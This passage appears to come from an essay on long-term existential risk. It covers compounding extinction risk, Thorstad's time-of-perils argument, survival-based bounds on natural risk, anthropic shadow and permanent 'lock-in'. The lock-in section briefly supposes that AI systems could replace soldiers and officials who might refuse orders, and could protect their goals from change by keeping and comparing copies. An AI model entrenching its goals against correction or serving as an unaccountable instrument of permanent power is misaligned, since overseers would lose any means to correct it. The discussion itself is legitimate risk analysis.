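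This case counts against the claim that those who pay for safety must lose to those who don't. Joining the treaty became more attractive than staying out because it restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones meet the cost. But the warning was unusually good, since it came decades before the worst damage and anyone could see the danger itself on a satellite map. Hobson also calls the solution "not-that-expensive", since manufacturers found substitutes. The treaty shows that countries can coordinate when the harm is already visible and the cost is moderate. It is weaker evidence that they can coordinate against a danger like Cthulhu, who does no harm until he wakes, however good the evidence that he is coming.

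### How small risks compound

Because extinction cannot be reversed, even a small risk matters if it never falls. A constant risk of 1 per cent per century leaves a 90 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, but almost no chance of surviving for 100,000. The author concludes that it is not enough for each generation to keep its own risk low, because the total chance of survival can still shrink towards zero.

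The table compares this with three cases in which the risk falls. In the last row, the risk starts at 1 in 6, Ord's estimate for the next 100 years, and drops after two centuries to 1 in 10,000, his estimate for natural risks alone.

| Risk per century | Survival after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
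| 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, and so on | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1%, halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 in 6 for two centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 69% | 63% | 0 |

If the risk halves each century, the risks for all future centuries add up to only 2 per cent, so the chance of surviving for ever stays near 98 per cent. Humanity has some chance of lasting for ever only if the sum of all future risks is finite. The author is right that this condition is very demanding, but a civilisation that fails to meet it can still last extremely long. In the second row, extinction is eventually certain, yet the chance of surviving for a billion years is about 85 per cent. The real dispute is whether people can make the risk fall, and how fast.

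Thorstad uses the term *time of perils hypothesis* for the view that risk is high now but will soon become very low. He traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves, after which some set limits and survive while others perish. Parfit similarly wrote, in a passage quoted in MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people used their growing powers well over the next few hundred years.

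In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk *r*, and the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*. Humanity can expect only four more centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, in this century and every later one, adds only a little more than half a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries. So people who think the risk is very high now can expect a long future only if they also think it will fall steeply. Thorstad argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak.

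Long-term goals can make the necessary fall in risk look smaller than it is. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against focusing on cumulative risk when the risk in each period matters. For example, a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years requires an average risk of about 1 in 95,000 per century. Thorstad also doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, will last for millions of years.

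Hobson is more hopeful, because he thinks much of the danger comes from new technology, so a civilisation that has invented everything it can will probably face little further risk. He also argues that if people always spend the same share of their resources on safety, a richer civilisation will spend more. The author replies that competition will reduce the share. Both could be partly right, in which case spending on safety will rise only if wealth grows faster than the share shrinks. If wealth doubles while the share falls by a third, spending rises by a third, though new dangers may raise the amount needed.

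Slowing technological progress doesn't necessarily help. If each major invention carries a 1 per cent risk, then 100 inventions leave a 37 per cent chance of survival whether they take one century or ten. Stopping leaves people exposed to natural dangers, and the author thinks competition would still steer slower progress. A reader suggests counting how much development a civilisation can achieve before it destroys itself, instead of how many years it lasts. By that count, a slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to make each invention safer. He guesses that a carefully chosen group with good institutions could manage at least 1,000 years' worth of development at the 2025 pace.

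Shocks that don't kill everyone can also compound. Suppose a civilisation's strength is equally likely to rise by 50 per cent or fall by 40 per cent in each period. On average it rises by 5 per cent. But one rise and one fall multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so after 100 periods a typical civilisation has about half a per cent of its original strength. The average is high only because a few lucky civilisations become enormously strong, and humanity can't share their gains. The author uses the standard formula for this effect, in which growth along a single path equals average growth minus half the variance of the shocks. If people could limit each fall to 30 per cent, one rise and one fall would multiply strength by 1.05, and after 100 periods the typical civilisation would be more than 11 times as strong as it began. Softening the worst shocks can therefore turn almost certain decline into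 growth, even if the shocks remain just as frequent.

### What humanity's survival so far can show

Humanity's long survival is evidence about the risks it has already faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the natural risk of extinction as a constant rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They ask which rates would make humanity's record very unlikely. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, a species would have about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 the chance would be about one in a million.

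| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of survival | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate may be much lower. The shortest record is enough to rule out a constant natural risk of 1 per cent per century, since the chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate is about 1 in 500 million. The bound from the genus *Homo* needs more caution because it measures the survival of the whole genus, and several of its species, including *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*, died out during those 2 million years.

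The anthropic principle suggests an objection, since anyone studying the past must belong to a species that has survived. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raised this problem for estimates of extinction risk. If intelligent life needed 10 million years without a large asteroid impact to evolve, every scientist would find no large impacts in the previous 10 million years, whatever the true rate of impacts.

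Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their bound. They modelled the step from early humans to people able to study their own past as taking a random amount of time. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but natural dangers usually wipe out a species within 1,000 years. Hardly any species would complete the step, and the few that did would have done so unusually fast, so their record would be about 1,000 years long, compared with our 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence against high risk. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for this distortion changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

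The objection succeeds if the step always takes almost exactly 200,000 years, because every surviving observer would then have a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such regular timing is implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing clearly varied. They also check the bound against evidence that isn't biased by our own survival. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at rates of up to about 1.8 per million species-years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both rates are well below the one-in-14,000 bound.

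According to *Forty years later*, the "Big Five" mass extinctions are no longer the five largest when researchers count the proportion of groups lost instead of the number. That hardly affects this check, since even counting all 18, mass extinctions are rare on the scale of human history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and rejects the claim that this kind of survivorship biases the historical record. An example from the philosopher John Leslie makes this view more plausible. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and they all miss. He would not have lived to observe the opposite result, but he still has excellent reason to think they meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival can be evidence of low natural risk even though nobody could have recorded our extinction.

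The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. It excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Modern conditions can also make natural events more dangerous, for instance if a government mistook a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. With Kennedy's lower figure, that gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound. Both inputs are guesses, but they show how new dangers could easily outweigh natural ones.

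### Permanent failures that people survive

Absorbing states include more than extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which Thorstad quotes, also covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of life's potential for a good future. People might survive under a tyranny that never ended, or a civilisation might permanently adopt values that left out something essential. Writers on the long-term future call this *lock-in*.

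Bad regimes have often ended because a ruler died, a rival state defeated them, their subjects rebelled or people changed their minds. Lock-in would require preventing all of these. A world government would have no rival states. AI systems might replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and they wouldn't grow old. They might also protect their goals, good or bad, from gradual change by storing several copies and comparing them. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error between checks, a majority will be wrong at only about 0.03 per cent of checks. Errors that affect every copy at once would weaken this protection, and nobody has tested whether it would work over centuries.

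Competition is a danger in the account of extinction, but it offers some protection against tyranny. If rivals always wear down any commitment that puts its holder at a disadvantage, they should wear down a tyranny's commitments as well. Hobson notes that a world government, or a single very powerful AI, could suppress destructive competition, and accepts that a competent one would itself be close to an absorbing state. Another reader thinks solving long-term problems requires a benevolent authority that nobody can challenge, and finds the implications troubling. Whoever designed such an authority would have to get its values right on the first attempt or leave some way to correct them.

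When there are several absorbing states, which a civilisation cannot leave once it enters them, the relative rates of entering them determine how likely it is to end up in each. Suppose a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance per century of extinction, a 1 per cent chance of a permanently bad order and a 2 per cent chance of a permanently safe and good one. Its long-run chances of the three outcomes are then 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Making all three rates ten times lower delays the outcome but leaves those chances unchanged. If people use the delay to halve the two bad rates, the chance of the good outcome rises to 67 per cent.

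The calculation assumes that people can recognise a good order. Many people would gladly have made permanent a future that Moorhouse and MacAskill would call a serious moral mistake. A society could reduce this danger by making only a few protections permanent, such as a ban on engineered plagues, and leaving nearly everything else open to revision. But anyone powerful enough to enforce that ban for ever could probably enforce much more.
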